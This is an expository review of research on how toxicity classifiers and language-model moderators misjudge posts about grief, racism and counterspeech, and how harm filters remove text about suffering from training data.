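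Speer had assumed that Perspective used word2vec, which represents words by the words that tend to appear near them, and corrected this in 2018 after hearing from the Perspective team. The sentence about the investment supports the complaint, since it criticises a decision without insulting anyone. But most of the other examples concern names and groups, and a few sentences chosen by a critic cannot show how heavily a classifier relies on negative feeling.

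A classifier that treats negative emotion as abuse makes an error called false sufficiency, which means treating one feature as enough for a label. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a spurious correlation, in which the feature has nothing to do with the label. Emotion words are sometimes what makes a sentence abusive, as in "They are disgusting." Deleting them from the training data would remove real evidence, so the classifier has to learn how the rest of the sentence changes their meaning.

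One way to measure the error is to use a challenge set in which both the abusive and the harmless sentences contain the feature. Developers can choose different thresholds for flagging a text, so Nejadgholi and colleagues calculate accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve is the average accuracy, and subtracting it from 1 gives the false-sufficiency score. If the set has equal numbers of abusive and harmless sentences, this simplifies to:

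false sufficiency = ½ × [1 − (mean score of abusive sentences − mean score of harmless sentences)]

A classifier that gives every abusive sentence 1 and every harmless sentence 0 gets a false-sufficiency score of 0. One that gives both kinds the same average score gets 0.5. The formula has a weakness, because a classifier that gives every sentence 0 also gets 0.5 even though it never flags anything. It is therefore necessary to check whether the harmless sentences are getting high scores.

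Challenge sets take work to write, so researchers also examine what happens inside the classifier. A neural classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers and calculates its score from them. To find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to negative emotion, researchers run the classifier on sentences that express the concept and on random sentences, then fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to that boundary. They then take ordinary tweets and calculate how quickly the abuse score would change if each tweet's numbers moved slightly in that direction:

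*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers for tweet *x*, *h* turns the list into a score for the abusive label, and ε is the size of the movement. If *S*(*x*) is positive, making the tweet slightly more like the negative emotion examples would raise its score. Two summaries cover all *N* tweets:

direction score = (number of tweets with *S*(*x*) > 0) / *N*

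magnitude score = (sum of all positive *S*(*x*)) / *N*

The direction score measures how often the concept raises the abuse score, and the magnitude score measures by how much. If the concept raises the abuse score by a tiny amount for every tweet, the direction score is 1 and the magnitude score is near 0. The classifier then associates negative emotion with abuse, but other words can easily outweigh the association, so a high magnitude is the warning sign. Researchers repeat the calculation with many vectors and compare the results with those for random concepts.

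### Sentiment words beside the names of groups

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) had already used the direction score in *Towards Procedural Fairness* to study a Detoxify model trained on the news-site comments. They chose 100 adjectives at each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and put each one into the sentence "They are ___." Each vector in that study was the average of the numbers for 50 such sentences.

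Very negative adjectives had a direction score of 0.87 for the toxicity label and 0.92 for insult. Moderately negative ones had 0.47 and 0.77, and neutral and positive ones had 0. For example, the model gave "I saw these people" a toxicity score of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, while "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

By contrast, negative adjectives had direction scores of only 0 or 0.01 for the model's threat, obscenity, identity attack and sexually explicit labels. A website that removed only threats might therefore wrongly remove fewer posts by mourners than one that used the same model to remove everything "toxic".

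The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups. For some labels, the model became sensitive to neutral adjectives and occasionally to positive ones, so the name of the group outweighed the sentiment. This happened even though the model's developers had trained it to make fewer mistakes about harmless comments that name groups. The researchers give "Muslims are grieving" as an example of a negative but harmless sentence. It names a group and describes a negative emotion, and both could raise its score.

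These results show what the model was sensitive to, but they do not give an error rate. "They are terrible" has no correct label without context, because "they" could mean immigrants or computers. Measuring an error rate requires sentences whose correct labels are known.

### Three classifiers on two challenge sets

The 2023 study provided such sentences and compared three classifiers, all built on the language model RoBERTa and named after their training data. Civil Comments is the Detoxify model from the earlier study. Jigsaw was trained on both the Wikipedia and the news-site collections, and TweetEval was trained on about 12,000 tweets labeled for offensive language.

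The first challenge set came from HateCheck, a public suite of 3,728 short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Nejadgholi and colleagues took 140 hateful sentences such as "[Group] are disgusting" and 140 harmless ones that object to such remarks, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." The groups included women, Muslims, disabled people and immigrants.

The false-sufficiency scores were 0.41 for Civil Comments, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval. By the formula above, TweetEval gave the hateful sentences and the objections to them the same average score, while the two averages differed by only 0.20 for Jigsaw and 0.18 for Civil Comments. All three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds, so their poor results did not come from missing the hate.

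TweetEval also stood out in the concept-vector results. For sentences that described protected groups with words of disgust or anger, its magnitude score was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. Jigsaw scored 0.04, about the same as for random concepts. Civil Comments scored 0.05, which was small but significantly above random.

The researchers wrote the second challenge set themselves to separate emotions from hate speech. It has 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences each for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, describing groups such as doctors, teachers, schoolchildren and "my neighbours". For sadness, a group is "known for being pathetic" in one abusive sentence, while its members "were crushed by the injustice" in a harmless one.

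| Classifier and measure | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, false sufficiency | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Jigsaw, false sufficiency | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| TweetEval, false sufficiency | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Civil Comments, magnitude | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw, magnitude | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval, magnitude | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

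TweetEval again did worst. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the better classifiers had learned to associate negative emotion with abuse but did not rely on it too heavily. Jigsaw's results on the second set support this, especially for disgust and sadness. But Jigsaw did much worse on the HateCheck sentences, possibly because the two sets use emotion words differently. In the printed examples from the second set, the abusive and harmless sentences use different emotion words, so a classifier could separate "pathetic" from "crushed" just by learning that the first is an insult. The HateCheck examples use "disgusting" in both sentences, so the classifier has to take account of "stop calling" to tell them apart.

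Sadness and fear generally had less influence than disgust and anger, although a few of the rounded magnitudes are equal. This is mildly reassuring for people who write about grief, but less so for people who are angry on a victim's behalf, like the writer of C. The two measures rank the emotions differently. Disgust had the most influence on Jigsaw, yet Jigsaw separated the disgust sentences best, so a word can have a strong influence without overriding its context.

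The vector scores also depend on how researchers build the vectors. The Detoxify model had a direction score of 0.87 for very negative adjectives in 2022, but only 0.48 for disgust words in 2023, a score not significantly different from random. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare classifiers. Even then, three classifiers are too few to show why one does better. Jigsaw had well over a hundred times as many labeled texts as TweetEval, but the two datasets also differed in their sources and labels.

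Neither challenge set tests a writer's own negative emotion, which the researchers leave for future work. The sentences in both sets describe what groups are like or how groups feel. In B, the writer is the one who is upset, so the low scores for sadness do not show that the better classifiers would not label B as abuse.

### Language models as classifiers

Many newer classifiers are language models that follow written instructions without training on labeled comments. Some still make mistakes similar to those of classifiers trained on skewed samples of comments. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three such models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. On harmless sentences that refer to hate in order to denounce it, Llama-3 was wrong 80% of the time, Flan-T5 69% and Mistral 42%. All three did worse when the sentence quoted the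 hateful words, with error rates of 77% to 94%. These sentences contain hateful language as well as negative emotion, so the models may have confused mentioning hateful language with using it.

More recent models do much better on HateCheck overall. Wang and Song tested four of them in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). Each model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones averaged above 0.95, which leaves little room for failures as widespread as those of earlier models. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its sentences during training.

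*Moderating Harm* (2025) compared GPT, Claude and Gemini with human reviewers on 5,080 YouTube comments. GPT's false positives often involved emotional breakdowns, dramatic language about personal change or support for someone's recovery. All three models wrongly flagged the same comment in only 12 cases. A website could therefore avoid many false positives by acting only when several models agree, but it would probably miss more abuse.

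Offensive words explain only some of these mistakes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms. GPT-4o was less likely to flag comments without these terms, but such comments were so common that even a low error rate produced many mistakes. Some of these false positives are debatable. The annotators had marked "I hope you have no children in school" harmless, but GPT's explanation that it belittles someone's parenting is plausible.

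Wang and colleagues also asked models to imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. The models were more likely to imagine debates, conspiracy theories or politics for comments they had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. Adding a topic before a comment also changed how often the models flagged harmless text. A language model might therefore flag B because it treats the sentence as part of a political quarrel, even if it does not treat sadness itself as abuse. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

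Clear instructions do not always prevent such errors. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes apply a broad idea of safety instead of the criterion in their instructions, and flag harmless text as a result.

Some of the latest models also make the opposite mistake, treating hostility as just an expression of feeling. Hy4 Preview missed 32 hateful HateCheck sentences about women but flagged the same sentences when they were about other groups. Eight of the 32 openly expressed negative emotion, for example "I really can't stand women like you." The model's explanations often described the sentences about women as personal dislike or as remarks about one individual, and giving it HateCheck's definition of hate speech did not solve the problem. E has a similar form, "Women like her deserve to lose their children,"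 so a model that makes this mistake could miss it.

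## What happens to posts by victims and their defenders

Challenge sets show what kinds of mistakes a classifier makes, but the people who wrote their sentences were not describing their own experiences. Some of the best evidence about real posts concerns people who told their neighbours about racism.

### Disclosures of racism

On social networks for neighbors, most posts are about things like lost cats, but people occasionally describe being insulted or followed because of their race. Researchers call this a disclosure. In *Won't you be my neighbor*, a psychology thesis that drew on millions of posts, Lee (2023) asked whether disclosures of racism get the same reception as accounts of other bad experiences.

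Moderation algorithms and human users both acted against disclosures of racism more often than against negative posts unrelated to race. Both kinds of post describe something unpleasant, so if only unpleasantness mattered, they should have been treated about equally. Something else in the disclosures probably made the difference, such as the names of racial groups, a repeated insult or an accusation against a neighbour. The disclosures may also have been more emotional. The algorithms could still be penalising sadness, since the comparison doesn't show whether they flagged too many of the other posts as well.

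*What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes five widely used algorithms from several companies, including the latest language models at the time. All five disproportionately flagged the disclosures as toxic, so replacing an older classifier with a language model would not have solved the problem then. However, a flag is only a recommendation, so we can't tell from these results how many posts the network took down.

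The human results weaken the case for fixing moderation by giving decisions back to people. They also matter for algorithms, because ordinary people's standards enter moderation systems through labeling, reporting and community governance, as *Whose Judgments Count* (2026) points out. If a developer used neighbours' reports as training labels, the classifier would learn the neighbours' reaction to disclosures as well as to abuse.

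Lee also studied people who had posted nothing and only saw the suppression happen. They felt more alienated from the community and the platform. Macpherson reports that Black Americans who witnessed such removals felt less welcome online and had a weaker sense of belonging. A platform that counts only the people whose posts it removed will therefore underestimate how many people a mistake affects.

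In research published in 2024, Lee and colleagues tested rewording the platform's guideline as a remedy. The new framing made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence disclosures. This suggests that at least some people who flag a disclosure are trying to apply a rule as they understand it. If they were acting only out of hostility to the person posting, the rewording would probably have made little difference.

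Rewording a guideline takes little effort, but it affects only those who read it. A classifier trained on old labels will keep making the same mistakes until someone retrains it. A language model given a written policy could use the new wording immediately, although wording that helps people may not help a model.

### Telling an insult from an account of one

Victims and abusers often write about the same things. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, studied this overlap in posts about subtle racism toward Black people. They call a racist remark an act and a victim's account of one a recall. "You're too pretty for a Black girl" is an act. An invented example of a recall is "A man at work told me I was too pretty for a Black girl, and everyone laughed."

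The researchers collected 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls from social media and labeled them by hand. Black workshop participants checked the labels and settled disagreements among non-Black annotators. Acts and recalls shared several themes, including appearance, criminality and ability. Both also used first-person pronouns and language about other groups.

A neural classifier trained on these posts nevertheless distinguished acts from recalls with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for always guessing "act". Older models that rely on short sequences of words were less accurate. The text of a post is therefore usually enough to tell a racist remark from an account of one. Commercial toxicity tools have trouble doing this partly because their developers trained them to score toxicity, not to distinguish between the two.

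The task was easier than moderation, though, because every post was either an act or a recall, while most posts on a real network are neither. Even at 95.4% accuracy, the classifier would mistake 46 of every 1,000 recalls for racism if its error rate were the same for both kinds of post.

Gunturi and colleagues argue that researchers should study wrongful removals and missed abuse together, because the same weakness can cause both. People who make subtly racist remarks often disguise them as jokes or compliments. Someone who recounts such a remark has to explain what was wrong with it, and may use much blunter language. A filter that reacts to blunt language could remove a woman's account of what a male coworker said to her, but leave up the same remark when he posts it himself.

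### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Saying that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while saying that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Reporting what another person said is also a kind of mention. The neighbour who says sentence E at the funeral uses it. If another mourner posts, "He said women like her deserve to lose their children, and nobody told him to leave," the post contains every word of E, but the writer is mentioning E to complain about the man who said it.

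Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can handle this difference in counterspeech, which is writing that answers hateful or misleading posts. They used existing collections of such posts paired with replies. In one pair, the hateful statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. Experts wrote the replies to hate, while social media users and recruited writers wrote the replies to misinformation, which was mostly about vaccines. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest word sequence shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

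The hate speech classifiers in the study performed much worse than an ideal classifier, which would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult | 4.44% | 61.11% |
| GPT-4 | 8.89% | 20.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.11% | 22.22% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.78% | 26.67% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.00% | 36.67% |
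| Perspective, identity attack | 21.11% | 33.33% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.44% | 77.78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 25.56% | 13.33% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 90, so a difference of a few points between two classifiers could be chance. The models are also old, and current ones probably wrongly flag fewer replies, given the high HateCheck scores of the newer models that Wang and Song tested. However, HateCheck's short invented sentences are simpler than real arguments.

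Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each text used the hateful or misleading words or mentioned them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. Both models wrongly flagged replies more often when they had made this mistake. Across both kinds of reply, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of those it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.54% of those it had correctly recognised as mention. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 28.31% and 14.44%.

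The gap is consistent with the confusion causing the wrongful flags, but some replies may be hard to understand, which would produce both mistakes. The lower figures show that GPT-4 sometimes flagged a reply even when it recognised that the writer was only mentioning harmful words.

Changing GPT-4's instructions gave better evidence about what causes the wrongful flags. The researchers defined use and mention for the model, told it that mentioning hateful words does not make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. Wrongful flags on replies to hate fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80% to 77.61%. For misinformation, wrongful flags fell from 10.21% to 4.18%, and the share caught fell from 91.98% to 89.57%. The examples and the explanation each helped on their own, but the full set of instructions worked best.

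Whether the new instructions are an improvement overall depends partly on how common each kind of text is. With them, GPT-4 would wrongly flag about 73 fewer of every 1,000 replies to hate, but it would miss about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful statements. If a site had more than about three hateful statements for every reply, the additional misses would outnumber the replies no longer flagged. A site could still reasonably accept several missed insults to avoid silencing one person who objects to them. The calculation assumes that real posts resemble the test pairs.

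#### Which replies classifiers get wrong

GPT-4's error rate varied with the group being defended. It wrongly flagged 12.15% of replies defending Jewish people, 4.83% of those defending Muslims, 1.18% of those defending women and none of those defending disabled people. A group's name alone may have raised some scores, as it did for the Detoxify model, but the hateful claims about each group also differ, and so do the words a reply has to repeat.

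Exact quotation seems to add to the risk of being wrongly flagged. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 9.84% of those without. The difference for replies to hate was similar, but only about seven of those replies contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote the harshest language word for word because quotation marks distance them from it. Witnesses also have reason to quote exactly, because an accurate account of a threat usually has to include the threat.

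Models made fewer mistakes about replies to misinformation when the writer disagreed strongly, using words such as "fake" or "lying", than when the writer politely explained how the vaccine works. Negative words can therefore protect a reply by making its author's attitude clear, though one might expect them to have the opposite effect on a sentiment-based classifier. A classifier that detects the harmful claim but not the quiet objection to it can wrongly flag a defender without making the error of false sufficiency.

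Part of the problem may start with the annotators. Hate speech projects often ask them whether a text "contains" rude or hateful language. A reply that quotes an insult to defend the victim does contain such language, so a careful annotator could mark it as abusive.

Exempting every mention would create another problem, because people could use the exemption to spread abuse. Someone could write "I'm only repeating what everyone says about her" and then repeat the abuse in full. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people can use counterspeech to harass political opponents. TikTok's rules, as they stood in 2023, allowed counterspeech only if it did not itself harass anyone. A moderator applying that rule still has to decide whether the writer is harassing someone.

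### Suicidal feeling, sex work and other subjects

Posts about suicide raise some of the same difficulties. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's self-harm categories flagged people who were arguing against suicide. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, an article mainly about drug safety advice, cites research suggesting that moderation of self-harm may silence helpful discussion and make it harder to find support. This worry is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how often moderation wrongly removes such posts.

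There is a good argument for moderating these posts strictly. In *Public and mental health professionals’ perspectives on social media and suicide exposure*, participants stressed that naming a suicide method or location can lead others to copy it. One said that after someone looks at a few posts about suicide, TikTok can recommend more and more of them. Others wondered whether sensational comments were pushing supportive ones out of sight.

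A rule could look for suicide methods and places rather than sadness alone, and leave up a mother's statement that she wanted to die after the funeral and phoned her sister. She might still be in danger, so a platform could reasonably refer her post to someone trained to help. Deleting it would leave her with less support.

Guard models can also flag text because of its subject, regardless of the writer's purpose. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with human annotators on 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the models flagged.

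That figure is the share of flags that the annotators rejected, not a false positive rate. As in the grief forum example, it can be high partly because harmful sentences are rare. A wrongful flag is still a serious problem for someone whose question or story the guard model blocks.

The annotators wanted some material removed. All three guard models flagged a sentence advertising the "endless possibilities" of performers on sex webcams, and an annotator agreed that it treated sex workers as objects. In other cases, annotators wanted to keep similar material because removing it would hide sex workers and their occupation. A guard model that blocks the whole subject removes some degrading advertisements, but it also removes what sex workers say about their own lives.

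None of these studies measures how often moderation removes accounts of rape, domestic abuse or war, or messages of mourning. Macpherson cites a 2021 report by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, which suggests that algorithms may treat words describing domestic violence as a violation. This is a plausible cause of removals, but it doesn't show how common they are. The findings on racism may not apply to these other posts, because a disclosure of racism often names a group and repeats an insult, while sentence B does neither. An account of rape may also be flagged under a platform's rules on sexual content as well as its rules on violence. Error rates for these other posts could be much higher or lower than those for disclosures of racism.

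### Removals on working platforms

User reports suggest that these mistakes also happen outside experiments. Gunturi and colleagues cite reports that Facebook and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about their own experiences of racism, sometimes through automated filters. Some users were locked out of their accounts for hours or days, a punishment known as "Facebook Jail". Others avoid the subject altogether, and the posts they decide not to write don't appear in platforms' removal records. In one survey that the researchers cite, about 43% of regular Black social media users felt anxious about discussing race in public online.

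Complaints about removal have different causes. Macpherson describes a study which found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people had posts and accounts removed more often than other users. Conservatives' removed posts were often offensive or misleading under the platform's rules, while transgender and Black participants often lost posts about their own identities that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Removal counts alone would not show this difference, even though the platforms may have applied their rules correctly to many of the conservatives' posts.

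*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes a case involving images on the social network Bluesky, where the self-harm label is largely automated. The case suggests that such systems can misjudge the harm in an image by relying only on its appearance and ignoring its context or purpose. A text classifier could make a similar mistake if it relied on a violent word and ignored the sentence around it, but the Bluesky case doesn't measure how often that happens.

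A single removal seldom shows which feature of a post caused it. Suppose a platform deletes a man's post about being called a slur outside a shop. The post contains the slur, the name of a racial group, a description of a threat and angry language, and several neighbours have reported it. Any of these could have led to the deletion, as could a moderator's hasty decision. To find the cause, someone would have to submit many versions of the post, changing one feature at a time. The man usually can't do this, and the platform may tell him only that he broke the rules.

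Hostile readers make the cause even harder to identify. Gunturi and colleagues describe how many people can flag a post about racism, vote it down and fill the replies with abuse. This burst of activity may prompt an automated system to send the post for review or removal, even if a classifier judges its words perfectly.

Audits can avoid some of these problems by submitting many texts to the same service. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) sets out a method for doing so with five services, seven datasets and nine identity groups. It measures how much more often a service wrongly flags text about a group than other text. This distinguishes a service that overflags text about one group in particular from one that overflags all text. The method tests only the classifier, not the user reports and human decisions that accompany it on a platform.

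Outsiders have also lost ways to study moderation decisions. According to Macpherson, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and X restricted access to its data and raised the price. York and McSherry recall arguing in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Now that automated moderation looks permanent, transparency and appeals matter more because users cannot wait for human moderators to return.

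### Abuse that stays up

Making classifiers less sensitive would help protect victims' posts, but it would also let through more abuse, much of it aimed at the same people. Moderators already miss many rule violations. Gunturi and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's moderators removed only one in 20 comments that broke widely shared rules in 2016, and one in 10 in 2020.

Abuse that classifiers miss affects other readers as well as its targets. *Identifying online racism*, a study of depression symptoms among Black adolescents, treats being the target of online racism and seeing it directed at others as two forms of racial discrimination. This slightly complicates the defence of victims' disclosures, since a victim's post that repeats a slur may also upset some readers who are tired of seeing it.

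Removing abuse can reduce it elsewhere on a platform. *X under Musk's leadership* cites earlier research that found hate speech fell across Reddit after the site banned hate communities. Followers of prominent offensive users also posted less toxic material after Twitter, now X, banned those users. A platform that stopped moderating to protect victims' testimony would lose these benefits.

How well people are protected also depends on which classifier a platform chooses. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a comparison of seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Some flagged hate speech that others accepted, and the disagreements were especially large for some targeted groups. A platform that changes systems to reduce wrongful removals could therefore unintentionally leave one community more exposed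 to hate speech.

In Gligorić and colleagues' results, Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged 4 of 90 defenders' replies and missed 55 of 90 hateful statements. Its toxicity score wrongly flagged 18 replies and missed 33 hateful statements. A platform that switched from the toxicity score to the insult score would therefore wrongly flag 14 fewer replies but miss 22 more hateful statements. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the toxicity score, wrongly flagging 8 replies and missing 18 hateful statements. A classifier that takes more of the text's meaning into account can reduce both kinds of mistake, so platforms do not always have to harm one group of victims to help another.

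Even a much better classifier would need someone to decide what it should remove. *Whose Judgments Count* simulated removals by groups of people with different mixes of gender, race and sexual orientation, then estimated how much toxicity each community would still perceive. Communities were not protected equally when some had less representation among the judges. The judges were not professional moderators and did not apply a particular platform's rules. It is hard to check whether the same thing happens in practice because platforms rarely disclose who their moderators and labelers are.

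Instead of deleting a disclosure that repeats a slur, a platform can put a warning over it, which lets readers avoid it without silencing the writer. The Brennan Center report that Macpherson cites found that platforms already used such gentler measures, but mostly for more dominant users, and sometimes removed posts by marginalised groups in bulk.

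## Filtering text about suffering out of training data

Like platforms, companies that build language models can delete or mark text, but they have to decide about a vast number of web pages at once. They do this before pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal details.

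To build a harm filter, a developer scores every document, sets a threshold and decides what to do with the documents that score above it. Developers usually drop them. Some have a language model rewrite them instead, and others keep them with a warning or a tag, so that the model being trained can learn to recognize harmful text without learning to imitate it.

### Scores and thresholds

The amount of text a filter removes depends heavily on its threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web text. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the text, while 0.3 removed 39%. Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goal. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filters with thresholds as low as 0.05. Perspective's scores are probabilities, so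 a threshold that low removes many documents that the classifier rates as probably harmless.

For its open multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) used a quota instead of a fixed score cutoff, dropping the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The quota makes the loss predictable, but a language loses 5% of its documents even if hardly any are abusive. If the classifier also gives high scores to accounts of violence, some of those accounts will be dropped too.

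### Why long documents are at risk

Perspective was trained on short comments, but pretraining collections include whole books. One way to score a long document is to cut it into pieces, score each piece and use the highest score. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective on web pages this way, with 500-character pieces and a threshold of 0.4.

Under this rule, longer documents are more likely to be dropped by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it flags a harmless document of *n* pieces is then:

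1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1% and mistakes are independent, a page of 5,000 characters (ten pieces) has a 1% risk, and a novel of 500,000 characters (1,000 pieces) has a 63% risk. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a violent scene can fill several pieces in a row, and this lowers the risk for a given *q*. But *q* will probably be much higher for a war novel than for a cookbook.

Suppose the mother in sentence A writes a memoir of 40,000 characters, and one of its 80 pieces repeats what the soldiers shouted. If that piece scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, the highest-score rule drops the whole memoir. A rule based on the average score, 0.11, would keep it, but would also keep a long pamphlet in which one paragraph calls for burning villages. A developer could instead remove only the high-scoring piece, but in a novel's funeral scene, that might delete the neighbour's cruel remark and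 leave the other mourners' reactions unexplained.

Longer documents tend to get higher toxicity scores. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, another large collection. Books had the longest documents in the Pile and the highest toxicity scores, although a separate classifier rated them as high quality. The researchers suggest that strong language and erotic subjects explain the scores, but they did not examine how much descriptions of suffering contributed.

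### Blocked words

Instead of scoring documents, C4's original filter removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes slurs and words such as "sex" and "porn", so the filter would remove a charity's page about helping victims of sex trafficking. It would probably let all five of sentences A to E through, including E, because none of them contains a slur, a swear word or a sexual term.

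*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by a blocklist into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages that a language model classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The paper recommended against using blocklists to build collections of web text.

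Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to newer web text. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Part of this gap comes from the list removing pornography as intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed by it and the other harm filters was pornographic actor. The researchers also found that replacing the list with a classifier does not settle what counts as harmful. A second classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

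### Murder reports and Bible verses

Classifiers can do particularly badly on old writing. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran an existing toxicity classifier on a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and periodicals, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. They read some of the highest-scoring passages.

One passage that scored 0.99 reports that a drunken man cut his own throat and then his mother's. The writer calls this a "dreadful act", so the passage describes violence without approving of it. Arnett and colleagues concluded that the classifier was very sensitive to words about violence and ignored style and context. Another high-scoring passage came from a page with an advertisement for baking powder and an article about the census. The researchers suspected that the words "army" and "fear, hate and strike" had raised its score, though none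 of them was used to express hostility.

Words about violence cannot explain every high score. A Bible passage about which foods to eat also scored 0.99, and Arnett and colleagues suspected that its archaic language was the cause. A French text about a church bell, full of capital letters and scanning errors, scored 0.97. The researchers did not change the passages to test these explanations, and they do not say how many harmless passages scored this high.

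#### Five scores instead of one

Arnett and colleagues replaced the single toxicity score with five. Four measure bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, and the fifth measures violence and abuse. On each, a text gets 0 if it mentions violence or a stereotype objectively, 1 if it only implies bias or suggests violence, 2 if it clearly expresses bias without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence.

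This scale separates depiction from endorsement, but the violence label partly undoes this because its definition includes "overly graphic descriptions of violence". The annotators also departed from the scale when they gave a violence score of 1 to a newspaper passage in which a family finds a child lying in the yard. They reasoned that a child's death may upset readers, but they also noted that the passage does not promote violence and is not toxic, so it should have scored 0 on the scale.

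The team labeled only 15 passages by hand and used them to choose a language model as annotator. They picked Llama 3.1 because Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and GPT-3.5 too low. Llama then labeled 2 million passages in nine languages. It was highly sensitive to any description of violent events, as were the other models they tried. In the data they selected for training, 36% of passages had a violence score above 0, compared with 2% to 12% for the other four scores.

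Next, they trained a small classifier, Celadon, to reproduce Llama's labels about 40 times faster. On about 133,000 new passages, Celadon gave the same violence score as Llama 79.9% of the time. It matched 98.5% of Llama's ability scores, but almost all of those were 0. On a measure that adjusts for how common each score is, its accuracy was 70% to 75% for all five types of score. These figures measure how well Celadon copies Llama, so they would not reveal a mistake that both models make.

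A passage's treatment depends on the sum of its five scores:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or 3 from a single score | Keep and add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite it |

A passage that scores only for violence can reach at most 3, so the murder report would get a warning at worst. The rule gives less protection to people attacked on several grounds at once. If a massacre survivor quotes what the killers said about her race, religion and sex, and the classifier treats the quotations as her own words, her testimony could score 7 or more. The rewriting model may still return the text unchanged if it classifies the testimony as harmless.

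Apertus's developers later trained their filter partly on these labels, but they merged the categories into one yes-or-no label and dropped the highest-scoring documents. This removed the option of keeping a violent passage with a warning.

### Harmful topics and harmful intent

Mendu and colleagues wanted a filter that would keep a page about suicide prevention and remove one that promotes suicide. They label each page separately for five harmful subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. A page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with the subject, "topical" if it discusses the subject without promoting harm, and "toxic" if it promotes harm. For example, a history of American riots is topical under hate and violence, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic.

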